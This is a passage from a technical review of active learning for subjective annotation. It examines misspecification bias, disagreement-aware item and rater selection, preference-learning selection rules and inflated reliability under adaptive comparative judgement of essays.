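The distance between two classifiers is the share of points that they label differently. For thresholds on a line, the coefficient is 2, because the thresholds within distance r of the best one cover a share r of the data on each side. The coefficient is much larger, at least 100, if the pluses occupy a short interval that contains 1% of the data and everything else is a minus. Until the program finds that interval, other short intervals are almost as plausible, so the surviving classifiers differ everywhere and the program has to query everywhere. Dasgupta notes that querying becomes efficient again once the program has located the interval. Finding a small set of items that reveals an unknown contrast is a similar problem.

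When the labels contain no errors, CAL needs roughly θ × d × log(1/ε) labels to reach error ε, where θ is the disagreement coefficient and d is the VC dimension, compared with about d/ε for random labelling. The saving is much smaller when the best classifier still has an error of ν. At high accuracy, the bound for DHM is about θ × ν times the bound for random labelling. If θ is 2 and the best attainable error is 30%, which is plausible for subjective judgements, DHM would need about 60% as many labels as random labelling, ignoring constants and logarithms.

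Recent results on the disagreement coefficient are mixed. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves that for decision trees the coefficient is not effectively bounded without extra assumptions, and that most of the saving in labels disappears without them. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives a version of CAL for neural networks whose label bound, under its assumptions, is never worse than the bound for random labelling. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) studies the case where one classifier has to work for several populations. There, the existing bound for an active learner can be worse than the bound for a passive one when the coefficient is large.

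Finding a good classifier is different from knowing that it is good. Hanneke reports a result by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan on active learners that must determine when they have enough labels for a given accuracy. For some targets and data, no such learner can outperform random labelling. This limit does not apply if the learner only has to find a good classifier, without certifying it. Claiming that a project's list of axes is complete is closer to certification.

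Dasgupta simulated an idealised version of DHM on a ten-dimensional problem where the best classifier had 5% error. This version used the true error of the best classifier to decide which classifiers to keep. It queried fewer than 70 of 500 points. It had no advantage over random labelling until the error fell to about 8%, but after 50 queries it had reached an accuracy that random labelling needed about 500 labels to match. In simpler simulations, DHM's queries were widely spread at first but later bunched around the boundary, despite the method's guarantee.

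### Active learning bias

Dasgupta's four-group model was misspecified, since no threshold could represent the true labels. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, study how much of the trouble comes from misspecification. Their selection rule is the expected-information rule described earlier, and they define the bias as

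active learning bias = (expected loss of the adaptively trained model / expected loss of the best model in the class) − 1

Both losses are averages over the whole population of inputs. A value of 0.5 means the trained model's loss is 50% higher than that of the best model in its class. Some excess is normal when there are few labels, so the important measure is the excess that remains after many labels.

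Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how the bias arises. Suppose the truth is y = x² for x between 0 and 6, all values of x are equally common, and there is no noise. The best straight line is y = 6x − 6, with an average squared error of 7.2. A program that assumes the truth is a straight line will query the two ends of the range, because those points determine the slope most precisely. With half the queries at 0 and half at 6, the fitted line is y = 6x, and its average squared error is 43.2, six times as large. More queries at the ends don't change the line. A quadratic curve fitted to points spread over even a small part of the range would match the truth everywhere.

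Sloman and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on noisy data. In each of 1,000 simulated experiments, they generated data from a random quadratic curve and fitted a model over 100 queries. When the model was quadratic or cubic, adaptive querying reduced the loss faster than random querying, and both ended at the same loss. When the model was a straight line, adaptive querying ended with a higher loss than random querying.

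No feedback loop was involved, because in a linear model with fixed noise, the expected information from a query does not depend on the answers so far. An experimenter could write down the whole list of queries in advance. An unrepresentative set of queries can therefore mislead a misspecified model even if nothing the model learns affects the next query.

The bias also grew with the degree of misspecification, which Sloman and colleagues measure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another) between the truth and the best model in the class. They found this for straight lines fitted to quadratic data and for quadratic curves fitted to cubic data. The queries were the same at every degree of misspecification, although the researchers had expected greater misspecification to produce worse ones. The extra bias therefore came from the poor fit between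 the model and the data it was given.

When they raised the model's assumed noise from the correct standard deviation of 100 to 1,000, adaptive and random querying ended with almost the same loss. To find out why, they repeated the simulation with the old queries and the new noise level. The bias again nearly disappeared, so the change in queries contributed little to the improvement. They conclude that wider predictions make the model more robust, partly because its highest measured misspecification fell from 4.44 to 1.85.

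Judging by those two numbers, much of the improvement seems to come from how misfit is scored. The Kullback-Leibler divergence divides the squared misfit by the assumed variance, so a standard deviation ten times as large gives the same misfit a hundredth of the weight. That reduces 4.44 to 0.04. The other 1.81 comes from the wrong noise level and would remain even if the line fitted the curve perfectly. The loss in these simulations weights misfit in the same way, so a model that assumes a lot of noise gets a smaller penalty for an equally wrong line. In a one-axis model, the equivalent would be treating a split on a missing axis as noise, which makes the predictions less overconfident but doesn't identify the axis.

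### A simulated choice experiment

With nonlinear models, each answer can affect the next query, so a loop is possible. Sloman and colleagues tested this with choices between a gamble and nothing. They generated 200 gambles, each with some chance of a gain and otherwise a loss. The model was a simple form of expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk. It has one free parameter, which sets how strongly a person responds to larger amounts:

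value of the gamble = (chance of gain) × (gain)^α − (chance of loss) × (size of loss)^α

The higher a gamble's value, the more likely the person is to accept it. Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 steps each to compare choosing gambles adaptively with choosing them at random, and measured the loss over all 200 gambles.

When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, adaptive and random querying both came close to the best attainable loss, and adaptive querying got there faster. In other simulations, they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. It gives losses extra weight and distorts probabilities, and Sloman and colleagues set its parameters so that no value of α could match it. Adaptive querying then ended with a systematically higher loss than random querying. Greater misspecification generally went with more bias, though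 less consistently than for the curves. Here too, assuming that choices were noisier reduced the bias.

An information rule can miss the problem, as it does with an even bet to win or lose $10. In the expected utility model, the gain and the loss cancel for every value of α, so the model predicts a 50% chance of acceptance. Someone who weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, with the other two parameters of prospect theory at 0.5, would accept about 33% of the time. Repeated answers to this bet would reveal the extra weight on losses. But since the prediction is the same for every α, the answer carries no information about α, and the rule gives the bet a score of zero. As with the fifth item that Ana, Ben and Cara rated, no setting of the existing parameter can explain the answers.

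Sloman and colleagues also simulated yes-or-no outcomes from a curved relationship and used a model that assumed a straight one. Adaptive querying did worse than random querying at all three noise levels they tried. The bias shrank as the assumed noise rose but did not disappear.

### Three parts of the error

The ratio used by Sloman and colleagues gives the size of the excess error but not its composition. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, split the error of a fitted model into three parts. "Best" below means the model in the class with the lowest error over the population:

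error = average of (best − truth)² + average of (fitted − best)² + 2 × average of (best − truth) × (fitted − best)

Tang and colleagues call the first part misspecification bias. Labels cannot reduce it, because even the best model in the class has it. The next part, estimation bias, is the distance between the fitted model and the best one, and it depends on which items the project labels. They call the last part error amplification or de-amplification. It is positive when the fitted model departs from the best one in the same direction as the best one departs from the truth, so the errors reinforce each other. It is negative when the directions are opposite, so the errors partly cancel.

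For the line fitted at the two ends of the curve, misspecification bias is 7.2 and estimation bias is 36. The last part is zero for this and any other line, because the best line's error at each point, multiplied by the gap between it and any other line, averages to zero. So in linear regression, choosing bad queries increases only estimation bias.

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error, in the form of a coverage ratio multiplied by a sum of terms for misspecification, sample size and amplification. The coverage ratio is the largest factor by which any region is more common in the population than in the training data. If the project labels a topic at a tenth of its natural rate, the ratio is at least 10, and the limit grows in proportion. If a topic gets no labels, the ratio is infinite and the limit does not constrain the error. They acknowledge that the ratio may not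 apply when the queries come from only part of the population, which is the case that matters most for starvation. The proof also treats the labelled items as independent draws, but in an adaptive project each query depends on earlier answers.

They propose two selection rules based on this analysis. The first, R-I, multiplies expected information by a term for representativeness:

score = expected information × (1 − λ × distance to the population after the query / distance before it)

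The distance is between the set of selected items and the population, and a larger λ puts more weight on making the labelled set resemble the population. R-IDeA multiplies this score by another factor meant to favour items on which the errors offset each other. Nobody knows the truth or the best model during a project, so the factor uses a second model trained to fit the same labels while predicting differently from the first. Items on which the two models' predictions differ widely get a higher score.

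The argument for this extra factor has a gap, because the distance between the fitted model and the best one doesn't determine the sign of the product of their errors. The argument relies on that product being large and positive whenever the models are far enough apart, since a positive product at a labelled item is what helps in the proof. But if the truth is 1, the best model predicts 0 and the fitted model predicts 5, the errors are −1 and 4, and their product is −4. In practice the factor is closer to query by committee with two members, which may be why it helps.

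Tang and colleagues tested the rules in three simulated settings, one of them at two degrees of misspecification.

| Setting | True process | Assumed model | Queries | λ at which R-IDeA did worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve fitting, mild | Quadratic curve | Straight line | 10 | None reported |
| Curve fitting, severe | Cubic curve | Straight line | 10 | 0.25 |
| Locating two sound sources | Source strength 0.4 | Source strength 1 | 30 | 1 |
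| Timing blood samples | One absorption rate | Two absorption rates | 10 | 0.25 |

In the main comparisons, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three settings. R-I also beat both random selection and the standard information rule over 20 runs on the quadratic curve. Tang and colleagues then divided each method's error by that of random selection. The ratio was 1 when the model was correctly specified. Under misspecification, it stayed above 1 for the standard rule and below 1 for R-IDeA, though R-IDeA's advantage shrank as the misspecification grew.

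The last column shows how much these results depend on tuning. A low λ worked badly for the cubic curve and the blood samples, while a high λ worked badly for the sound sources. R-IDeA has another setting, which controls how far apart the two models must be, and its best value also varied. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of both settings to future work. An annotation project could choose them by test error only if it already had representative labels to test on.

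The sound-source experiment also complicates the case for representative data. As the standard rule and R-I made more queries, their selected points became more like the population, yet their errors rose slightly. R-IDeA had the least representative points and the lowest error of all the methods, both here and on the blood samples. Unrepresentative queries can therefore help a misspecified model if they fall in the right places. Tang and colleagues credit de-amplification for this. De-amplification cannot explain the gain on the quadratic curve, at least in terms of their own three parts, because the last part is zero for every straight line. R-IDeA must have gained there by bringing the fitted line closer to the best one.

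### From prediction error to axes

A basis with too few axes is a misspecified model, so the central result applies to it. Selection can make the model worse than it needs to be, and more labels of the same kind may not fix it. Suppose 30% of a pool divides raters along axis A and 70% along an unrelated axis B, each with a variance of 1, and the project fits only one axis. The best choice is B, which leaves an average squared error of 0.3. If the labels come almost entirely from A items, the project learns A instead, and its error over the pool is 0.7. In Tang and colleagues' terms, this error is the sum of a misspecification bias of 0.3, an estimation bias of 1 and a remaining term of −0.6. The active learning bias is 0.7/0.3 − 1, or 1.33.

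The last part is zero in linear regression but not here, because the model learns rater weights and item loadings together. It is negative because the learned axis covers the items that the best axis misses. This only partly offsets the loss from missing the B items, which are more common.

However, none of these studies counts axes or measures how stable they are. In the example above, the project reports one axis whether it learns A or B, so a higher prediction error does not by itself make the basis look more compact. Dasgupta's threshold is the closest to a stability result, but it concerns a single number. The choice experiment also simulates people one at a time, while a project that studies value differences has to learn from many raters at once and work out which of them differ in the same way.

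Another difference is that none of these studies selects items by predicted rater disagreement. Sloman and colleagues and Tang and colleagues start from rules that select items for information about the model's parameters, and Dasgupta's naive learner selects points near a boundary. The even bet shows that selecting by predicted disagreement could make a model's error easier or harder to find, depending on how items are scored. If a project scores items by the total predicted variance of the answers, including noise, a bet with a predicted 50% acceptance rate goes to the top of the queue, and the project soon finds out that the model is wrong. If it scores only the predicted differences between people, the bet goes to the bottom, because the model gives everyone the same chance of accepting.

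## Experiments on datasets with many raters

Experiments on active learning with subjective labels mostly use existing datasets. The researchers hide the labels, reveal them in batches chosen by a selection rule, and compare the resulting model with one trained on randomly chosen labels. This shows how many labels each rule needs to reach a given score. It could also show which items a rule rarely selects, but few studies report that.

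### Querying where two entropies differ

Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, wanted a classifier that predicts how people's answers to an item are spread, not just the majority answer. Their method, Disagreement Aware Active Learning, collects several labels on each item in a small random sample and trains a regression model to predict the entropy of raters' answers from the text. It then repeatedly retrains the classifier and queries the items with the highest score:

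score = | entropy of the classifier's prediction − predicted entropy of raters' answers |

This method scores an item by the difference between the predicted entropy of its raters' labels and the entropy of the classifier's prediction, whereas a plug-in rule queries the items with the most predicted disagreement. Suppose the regression model predicts that raters will split evenly on a yes-or-no item, which is an entropy of one bit. If the classifier also predicts an even split, the item scores 0, although a plug-in rule would rank it at the top. If the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 95%, its entropy is 0.29 bits and the item scores 0.71, because the classifier looks overconfident. An item gets the highest score, 1, if the classifier gives one answer a probability of 100% and raters are predicted to split evenly, or if the classifier predicts an even split and raters are predicted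 to agree. A plug-in rule would rank the second kind of item last.

The score resembles expected information, but it uses the regression model's prediction in place of the entropy that would remain if the parameters were known. Expected information is never negative, whereas the two models' predictions can differ in either direction. An item can therefore reach the top of the queue because the classifier is too confident about it, which gives the method some protection against a misspecified classifier.

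Baumler and colleagues tested the method on five-point ratings of respect, dehumanisation and genocide for 17,282 social media comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, with an average of 3.35 labels per comment. They also tested it on toxicity ratings of 20,000 Wikipedia comments, first with ten labels per comment and then with five. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, which is zero when the two are identical, and averaged it over five runs. The table shows the number of labels each alternative needed to match the method, divided by the number the method used.

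| Task | Chance that two raters disagree | Random items, one label each | Highest entropy, one label at a time | Highest entropy, several labels at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | 69% | 1.80 | >2.32 | >7.60 |
| Respect | 52% | 1.25 | >1.47 | 3.52 |
| Genocide | 37% | >1.25 | >1.28 | >2.80 |
| Toxicity, ten labels | 52% | >1.20 | >1.32 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity, five labels | 52% | >1.25 | >1.36 | 0.90 |

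*The sign > means that the alternative never matched the method within the labels tested.*

On dehumanisation, the method needed about 566 labels, including those for the regression model, while random selection needed 1,022. Only entropy querying with several labels at once beat the method, and that was on toxicity. Ordinary entropy querying did worse than random selection on dehumanisation and better on genocide, where raters mostly agree. Baumler and colleagues suggest that ordinary entropy querying fails on disputed items because it is designed to reduce the classifier's entropy to zero, when the true entropy is well above zero.

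The method did concentrate its labels. In the second half of training on toxicity, about two-thirds of new labels went to comments that already had at least one label, mostly comments with high predicted disagreement. Much of this is useful because estimating the spread of a comment's ratings takes several labels. The replay also limits the concentration, because no comment can receive more labels than the dataset holds for it.

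The method could still collect too few annotations for items on which both models wrongly predict agreement. The regression model learns from the initial sample, and for the respect ratings, the best size for that sample was close to 100 items. If a contrast appears in only 1% of the pool, a random sample of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Even if the sample includes a yes-or-no item on which raters are evenly split overall, three raters will all give the same answer a quarter of the time.

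### A separate output for each rater

A model of axes requires data on who gave each answer, unlike a model of how answers are spread. In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) trained a language model with a separate output for each rater and used the outputs to choose what to label. If each output is a weighted sum of shared text features, this comes close to the table of rater weights and item loadings, and an analyst could extract axes from the outputs' weights, though Wang and Plank did not.

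They used two hate speech datasets. HS-Brexit has 1,120 tweets, each labelled by the same six people, so its table is complete. The Gab Hate Corpus has 27,665 posts and 18 raters, with at least three labels per post. One of the five selection rules they compared was random, and another was the variance of the raters' predicted votes:

vote variance = average over raters of (predicted vote − average predicted vote)²

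Of these published studies, this one comes closest to testing the plug-in rule. With six raters and votes of 0 or 1, the score is 0.25 when the model predicts a three-three split and 0 when it predicts unanimity. Another rule took the entropy of the pooled outputs, which mixes rater disagreement with model uncertainty.

Choosing items by vote variance worked well for predicting individual raters' labels on HS-Brexit, and choosing them by pooled entropy worked well overall on both datasets. Scores levelled off after about 30% of the labels. At that point, the model trained on items chosen by vote variance had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 52.3 against the majority vote, compared with 55.8 for training on all the data.

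Wang and Plank also measured how closely the spread of predictions across raters matched the real spread. By this measure, random selection was slightly better than pooled entropy on HS-Brexit, while pooled entropy did well on the Gab corpus. This suggests that the best labels for predicting votes may not be the best for learning where people differ. But HS-Brexit has only six raters, too few to show much about axes in a larger population.

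### Choosing raters as well as items

In 2024, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, separated the choice of item from the choice of rater. Their program first picked items, either at random or by the highest entropy of the model's prediction. It then picked one rater for each item by one of four rules:

- a random rater;
- the rater who had most often given the label that was rarest so far;
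- the rater whose earlier items were least like the new one;
- the rater least similar to the others available for the item.

The seven tasks came from three datasets. DICES supplied one task, with safety judgements of 990 chatbot conversations by 172 raters and about 73 labels per conversation. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus supplied three tasks on moral content, with 23 raters and about four labels per tweet. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus supplied the other three tasks. Each result is an average over three splits of the data.

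The next table shows the share of labels saved, compared with using the full training set, when each model reached its best validation score. The raters in the one-rater columns were chosen at random.

| Task | Random items, one rater | Uncertain items, one rater | Random items, all raters | Uncertain items, all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | 36.8% | 36.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Moral content (care) | 1.6% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 12.7% |
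| Hate speech (dehumanisation) | 50.0% | 7.8% | 60.1% | 24.7% |

The dehumanisation row agrees with Baumler and colleagues' finding on the same corpus. Random selection reached its best score with half of the labels or fewer, while selecting uncertain items required at least three-quarters, and the final divergence was almost the same. The learning curves suggest a likely reason. Under the entropy rule, accuracy for individual raters fell early in training on moral content, and hate speech showed a similar pattern. van der Meer and colleagues explain that the rule kept selecting items that already had labels to lower their entropy, although the raters' differences were irreconcilable. This is direct evidence that labels concentrate on disputed items.

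The chatbot results provide little evidence about item selection. Each round selected a number of items equal to 5% of the number of labels, or every training item if there were fewer. The training set had about 58,000 labels, 5% of which is 2,900, but only about 790 conversations, so each round apparently covered all of them. This would explain why random and uncertain selection gave identical scores under three of the four rater rules.

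Choosing raters did help on that dataset. Pairing uncertain items with raters who had seen the least similar material gave an F1 score of 63.1 against the majority label, compared with 53.2 for random raters. It saved only slightly more labels, 38.2% compared with 36.8%. Sending raters unfamiliar topics could also help with axes, since the model can relate two topics only if some people have rated both.

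Choosing the raters least similar to the others can exaggerate disagreement. When the program did this, only 17% of conversations had about the right amount of disagreement late in training, compared with 64% when it chose raters at random. Many conversations looked more divisive than they were. Choosing too narrow a set of items can instead hide an axis of disagreement.

### The efficiency case

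These results are a good reason to use disagreement-aware selection. Baumler and colleagues report that their method needed at least 24% fewer labels on average than its strongest competitor, and 45% fewer on dehumanisation. It also worked when raters mostly agreed, so a team doesn't have to know in advance how divisive its task is. For hate speech, needing fewer labels also means that fewer people have to read upsetting material.

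Needing fewer labels could even reduce the risk of a feedback loop, because careful selection can leave some labels for broader coverage. On dehumanisation, a project with 1,022 labels could use 566 to match the results of random selection and the other 456 for random items or additional raters. Using all 1,022 on random items would give a broader sample but a less accurate model of the known disputes.

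However, most of the rules that produced these savings are not plug-in rules. The method with the largest measured advantage starts from a random sample and gives a low score to splits among raters that its classifier already predicts. Only the vote-variance experiment tests something close to a plug-in rule.

All of these studies also measure annotation effort in labels rather than time. Gruber and colleagues' review lists equal difficulty or cost per item among the standard assumptions of active learning that often fail in practice. If the selected items took about 32% longer to judge, using 24% fewer labels would save no time.

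### Active and random selection in preference learning

More recent comparisons come from training language models on preferences, where a judge picks the better of two responses. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. In each round, the model generated new responses, and a selection rule determined which pairs a judge would label. The active rule kept the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then selected the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. The comparison rule selected pairs at random within the same labelling budget.

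The experiments used 10,000 examples for each of three goals (harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions) and four models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The active rule did not consistently increase how often the judge preferred the trained model to the starting one, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

Active selection did help in one setting where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety model as judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points under random selection and rose by 0.06 under active selection. But the standard deviation under random selection was 15.90 points, so the average reflects a few runs that collapsed. Oh and colleagues' result weakens the case that active selection makes preference learning more efficient, though they tested only one active rule. Their judges were AI models, so the result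 provides no evidence about axes of human disagreement.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) gives a reason why choosing pairs with large estimated differences may stop working. Early on, the reward estimate is poor, so labeling some of these pairs reveals its errors. Later, the estimate is already right on more of these pairs, so labeling them improves it little. Similarly, the later queries in the worked example went to the topic the model had already learned.

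Zhao and Jun (2026) make a stronger case for active selection in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They prioritise pairs for which the model cannot yet tell which response is better, even if its estimates for other pairs are less precise. Whether the model can tell depends on how far the estimated difference between the responses is from zero, as well as on how precise that estimate is. They prove a bound on the number of labels their design needs, and report better results than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

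Zhao and Jun's proof assumes a single true set of preferences, so a 50–50 pair is one whose two options are about equally good. In a population, it may instead be a pair on which two groups feel strongly and disagree. Without information from other pairs, a pair with a 51–49 split would need about 9,600 labels to establish the majority's choice with 95% confidence. A few dozen labels would show that opinion is divided, and the rest would help determine the majority's choice without explaining why people differ. The rule could therefore concentrate labels on divisive pairs even though it does not select for disagreement between people.

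### Large samples with little bias

The loop is not inevitable. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (Prabhu, Dognin and Singh, 2019) reports 2,304 experiments on eight text classification datasets with between 120,000 and 3.6 million items. With FastText, a small neural classifier, entropy querying caused almost no bias towards particular classes. On a dataset with 14 equally common classes, the selected items were as varied in class as if they had been spread evenly over about 12.3 classes.

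The starting sample also mattered little. On Sogou News, selections that began from different random samples shared 77.8% of their items, compared with 81.0% when they began from the same sample and 0.8% expected by chance. This is good evidence against a feedback loop in which early chance differences determine all later selections.

Naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, was less reliable. On Yelp reviews with two classes, its selections from different starts shared only 16.0% of their items. On Sogou News, its individual batches were unbalanced but the final sample was nearly balanced, so later batches must have corrected the imbalance in earlier ones.

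In *D-CALM*, Hassan and Alikhani (2023) found much more skew with smaller annotation budgets. One of their tests used about 5,000 examples of hate speech labelled by target. They started with 50 randomly chosen examples, then added the 50 on which the BERT language model was least certain. After one round, the selected examples included at least 25 aimed at Jews on average and fewer than five aimed at people of colour. Their own method groups similar texts, estimates the error in each group, and selects more examples from groups with more errors. It doubled the number of examples aimed at people of colour.

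The two findings are compatible because Prabhu and colleagues used balanced classes and thousands of labels, while Hassan and Alikhani used uneven classes and at most 300 labels. An annotation project that needs many raters per item may label a number of items closer to the smaller study's. The correction in Hassan and Alikhani's method also relies on a labelled development set of about 500 examples, which is more than its whole training budget.

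Both studies concern starvation of known classes. Prabhu and colleagues explicitly exclude settings in which new classes or clusters appear over time. A selection that is balanced across known classes can still miss a distinction within one of them that nobody has labeled. If different starting samples lead to the same selection, the selection rule is consistent, but every run could still miss the same kinds of items.

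### Limits of prediction scores

None of these studies compares the axes learned from selected labels with those learned from random ones. They score majority predictions, individual predictions or the spread of answers, and a good score need not mean that the model has found the right axes. Suppose half of a population says yes to an item about taxes and half says yes to one about farm animals. The answers could come from one axis or from two unrelated ones:

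| Answer on taxes, answer on animals | One axis | Two unrelated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes, no | 0% | 25% |
| No, yes | 0% | 25% |
| No, no | 50% | 25% |

A model that predicts a 50–50 split on each item has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of zero in both cases. It has no information about whether the same people say yes to both items, which determines the number of axes.

Predicting each rater's own answers is a better test, and Wang and Plank include it, as do van der Meer and colleagues. But average accuracy over the pool changes little when a difference between raters affects only a few items. If 5% of yes-or-no items depend on a missing axis of disagreement, and accuracy on them is 50% instead of 90%, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points. Still, the selection rule did not choose the test items in these studies, which gives them an advantage over a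 project that tests itself on the items it selected.

Another problem, according to Gruber and colleagues, is that most active learning research treats differences between labels either entirely as error or entirely as real differences of opinion. They place both Wang and Plank and van der Meer and colleagues in the second group. They also point out that researchers reason circularly, taking variation in labels as evidence that a task is subjective and then using its subjectivity to decide how much of the variation is genuine. Many of the adaptations in their review still need empirical tests.

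Axes of disagreement could help separate opinion from error, because systematic views follow the same pattern across many items and random mistakes rarely do. But selecting items by predicted disagreement may give raters confusing items instead of the related ones that would reveal such patterns.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need a dataset in which many raters judged every item. Researchers would set aside a random audit set and fit reference axes to all the remaining labels. They would then hide those labels and run the full labelling cycle with several selection rules: random selection, highest predicted disagreement, expected information, and a version of the rule that Baumler and colleagues proposed. Each rule would get the same number of labels and the same starting samples, some random and some deliberately lopsided.

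Because the axes can rotate, the comparison should consider them together rather than match them one by one. It could measure how much of the raters' variation along each reference axis the learned axes can jointly reproduce. Suppose the reference has two equally strong, unrelated axes. A learned model that recovers only the first would reproduce all of the variation along that axis and none along the second, even if the model looks stable. Comparing reference axes fitted to two random halves of the items would show how much agreement to expect from noisy data.

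Each link of the loop needs its own measurement:

| Link | Measurement | Result if the loop occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Label concentration | Share of new labels on items with large loadings on axes already found | Higher than under random selection |
| Starvation | Labels on items that bring out reference axes not yet found | Lower than under random selection |
| Apparent compactness | Effective dimension of the fitted model over the whole pool | Lower than under random selection and in the full table |
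| Apparent stability | Change between refits, and distance from the reference axes | Small change but large distance |

The comparison with random selection at equal budgets matters because an axis of disagreement can go undetected in a small sample under any selection rule. The researchers could also add an artificial contrast with known rater weights to 1%, 5% or 20% of the items, and measure how common it must be before they can detect it under each rule. This would test discovery of an additional axis even if the original data had only one important axis.

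A first version of the experiment could use existing annotations, though each dataset has drawbacks. In HS-Brexit, every rater labelled every item, but there were only six raters. DICES has 172 raters, but about 58% of the possible ratings are missing. PluriHarms has no missing ratings, but Li and colleagues favoured prompts they expected to be borderline. A larger dataset with items chosen randomly from several topics would allow a much better test.

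If selecting items by highest predicted disagreement recovered the reference axes as well as random selection did, even from lopsided starts, the feedback loop would be a minor concern for data of that kind. If it repeatedly produced stable axes that missed a contrast found by random selection, the experiment would establish every step of the loop, at least for that dataset. If every selection rule failed, that would suggest the budget was too small or the model too restrictive.

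## Reliability and dimension estimates from selected comparisons

Educational researchers have run an experiment close to the missing one, though on a single scale instead of several axes. Examiners judged the same 150 essays using both adaptively and randomly selected comparisons, and the adaptive results looked far more reliable than they were. This experiment concerns apparent stability. The nearest evidence on apparent compactness comes from political science, where scholars have asked whether legislatures look one-dimensional because of what their leaders put to a vote.

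### Comparing essays in pairs

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two essays and decides which is better. A program then fits one scale of quality to many such decisions, usually with the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds that essay i beats essay j = score of i − score of j

Two essays with equal scores are equally likely to win, and an essay one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, so analysts can set the average score to zero.

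Alastair Pollitt proposed adaptive comparative judgement, which uses the scores so far to choose later pairs. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) explain in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that the method pairs essays of similar strength because those comparisons are more informative. A comparison with even odds gives about five times as much information about the gap between two scores as one that the better essay would win 95% of the time.

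Selecting evenly matched pairs resembles selecting by predicted disagreement, since the model predicts that judges will split on such pairs. But in this model the split is due to chance, whereas in a model with axes part of it would be due to differences between judges.

The usual measure of trust in the finished scale is scale separation reliability, or SSR. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, give the formula:

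SSR = (variance of estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of estimated scores

The numerator estimates how much of the score variance is not due to measurement error. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 1, the SSR is 0.75. If the variance is 9 and the errors are the same, the SSR is 0.89. The SSR therefore rises when the scores spread out, whatever the cause. Researchers can check the SSR in a simulation, where the true scores are known, by comparing it with the squared correlation between true and estimated scores.

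### How coin flips produce a reliable scale

In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate the SSR substantially. The SSR exceeded 0.8 in some cases even when the data were random.

To see how this can happen, suppose all the essays are equally good, so every judgement is a coin flip, and each essay is first compared with eight others chosen at random. One essay wins six of its eight comparisons by chance. Its odds against an average essay then look like three to one, which gives it a score of ln 3, or about 1.1.

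Suppose an average essay wins six of its first eight comparisons against random opponents by luck, which gives it a score of about 1.1. If its next eight opponents are also random, it will win about four times. It then has ten wins out of 16, and its score falls to about 0.5 because the early luck counts for less. Under adaptive pairing, its next opponents are other essays that reached about 1.1 by luck. It again wins about four times, but that is the predicted result between essays with equal scores, so its score stays at about 1.1. Comparisons within the lucky group provide no information about how far the group is from the other essays.

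If the essay again wins six of the eight comparisons by chance, its score rises to about 1.7. With the same 12 wins out of 16 against randomly chosen opponents, its score would have stayed at 1.1.

The next table extends the example to the whole set of essays. It is a rough calculation that treats every comparison as equally informative and assumes many essays at each score.

| Schedule for 16 comparisons per essay | Variance of scores | Average squared standard error | SSR |
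|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two blocks of eight, matched by score after the first | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Four blocks of four, matched by score after each | 1.42 | 0.25 | 0.82 |

The correct SSR is zero in every row because the essays do not differ. Every essay has 16 comparisons, so the standard errors are the same throughout and only the spread changes.

Hamilton and Tawn prove that the fitted scores depend only on which essays were compared and which one won each comparison, so the same results give the same scores whether or not the pairing was adaptive. Adaptive pairing causes problems before the scores are fitted, by making results that produce extreme scores more likely.

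They also simulated 100 essays that did differ, with a true standard deviation of 2 and 20 comparisons each. The adaptive schedule used the Swiss system from chess tournaments, pairing essays with similar numbers of wins. Maximum-likelihood scores are infinite for an essay that wins or loses every comparison, so they tried four penalties that keep the scores finite. All four worked well with random pairs, but with Swiss pairs they all placed the strongest essays too high and the weakest too low, and only one kept the overall standard deviation close to 2.

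### The same essays under two schedules

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulated data did not represent real assessments. Earlier adaptive studies could not resolve this objection, because their estimates of a realistic spread of scores would come from scales that might have been inflated. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore ran adaptive and non-adaptive schedules on real essays.

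The essays came from the GCSE, an exam that most pupils in England take at 16, and averaged about 500 words. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes the task as a diary entry or blog about a change of mind. In the adaptive arm, 18 examiners compared 150 essays, and each essay appeared 14.4 times on average. In the random arm, 16 other examiners compared the same essays, and each appeared 13.3 times on average.

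The adaptive arm's examiners also compared 20 of the essays in an all-play-all design, in which an essay's score cannot affect which essays it is compared with. A few comparisons were missing because one examiner dropped out and the researchers excluded another, who had averaged one second per judgement. Each essay was still compared with 17 of the other 19.

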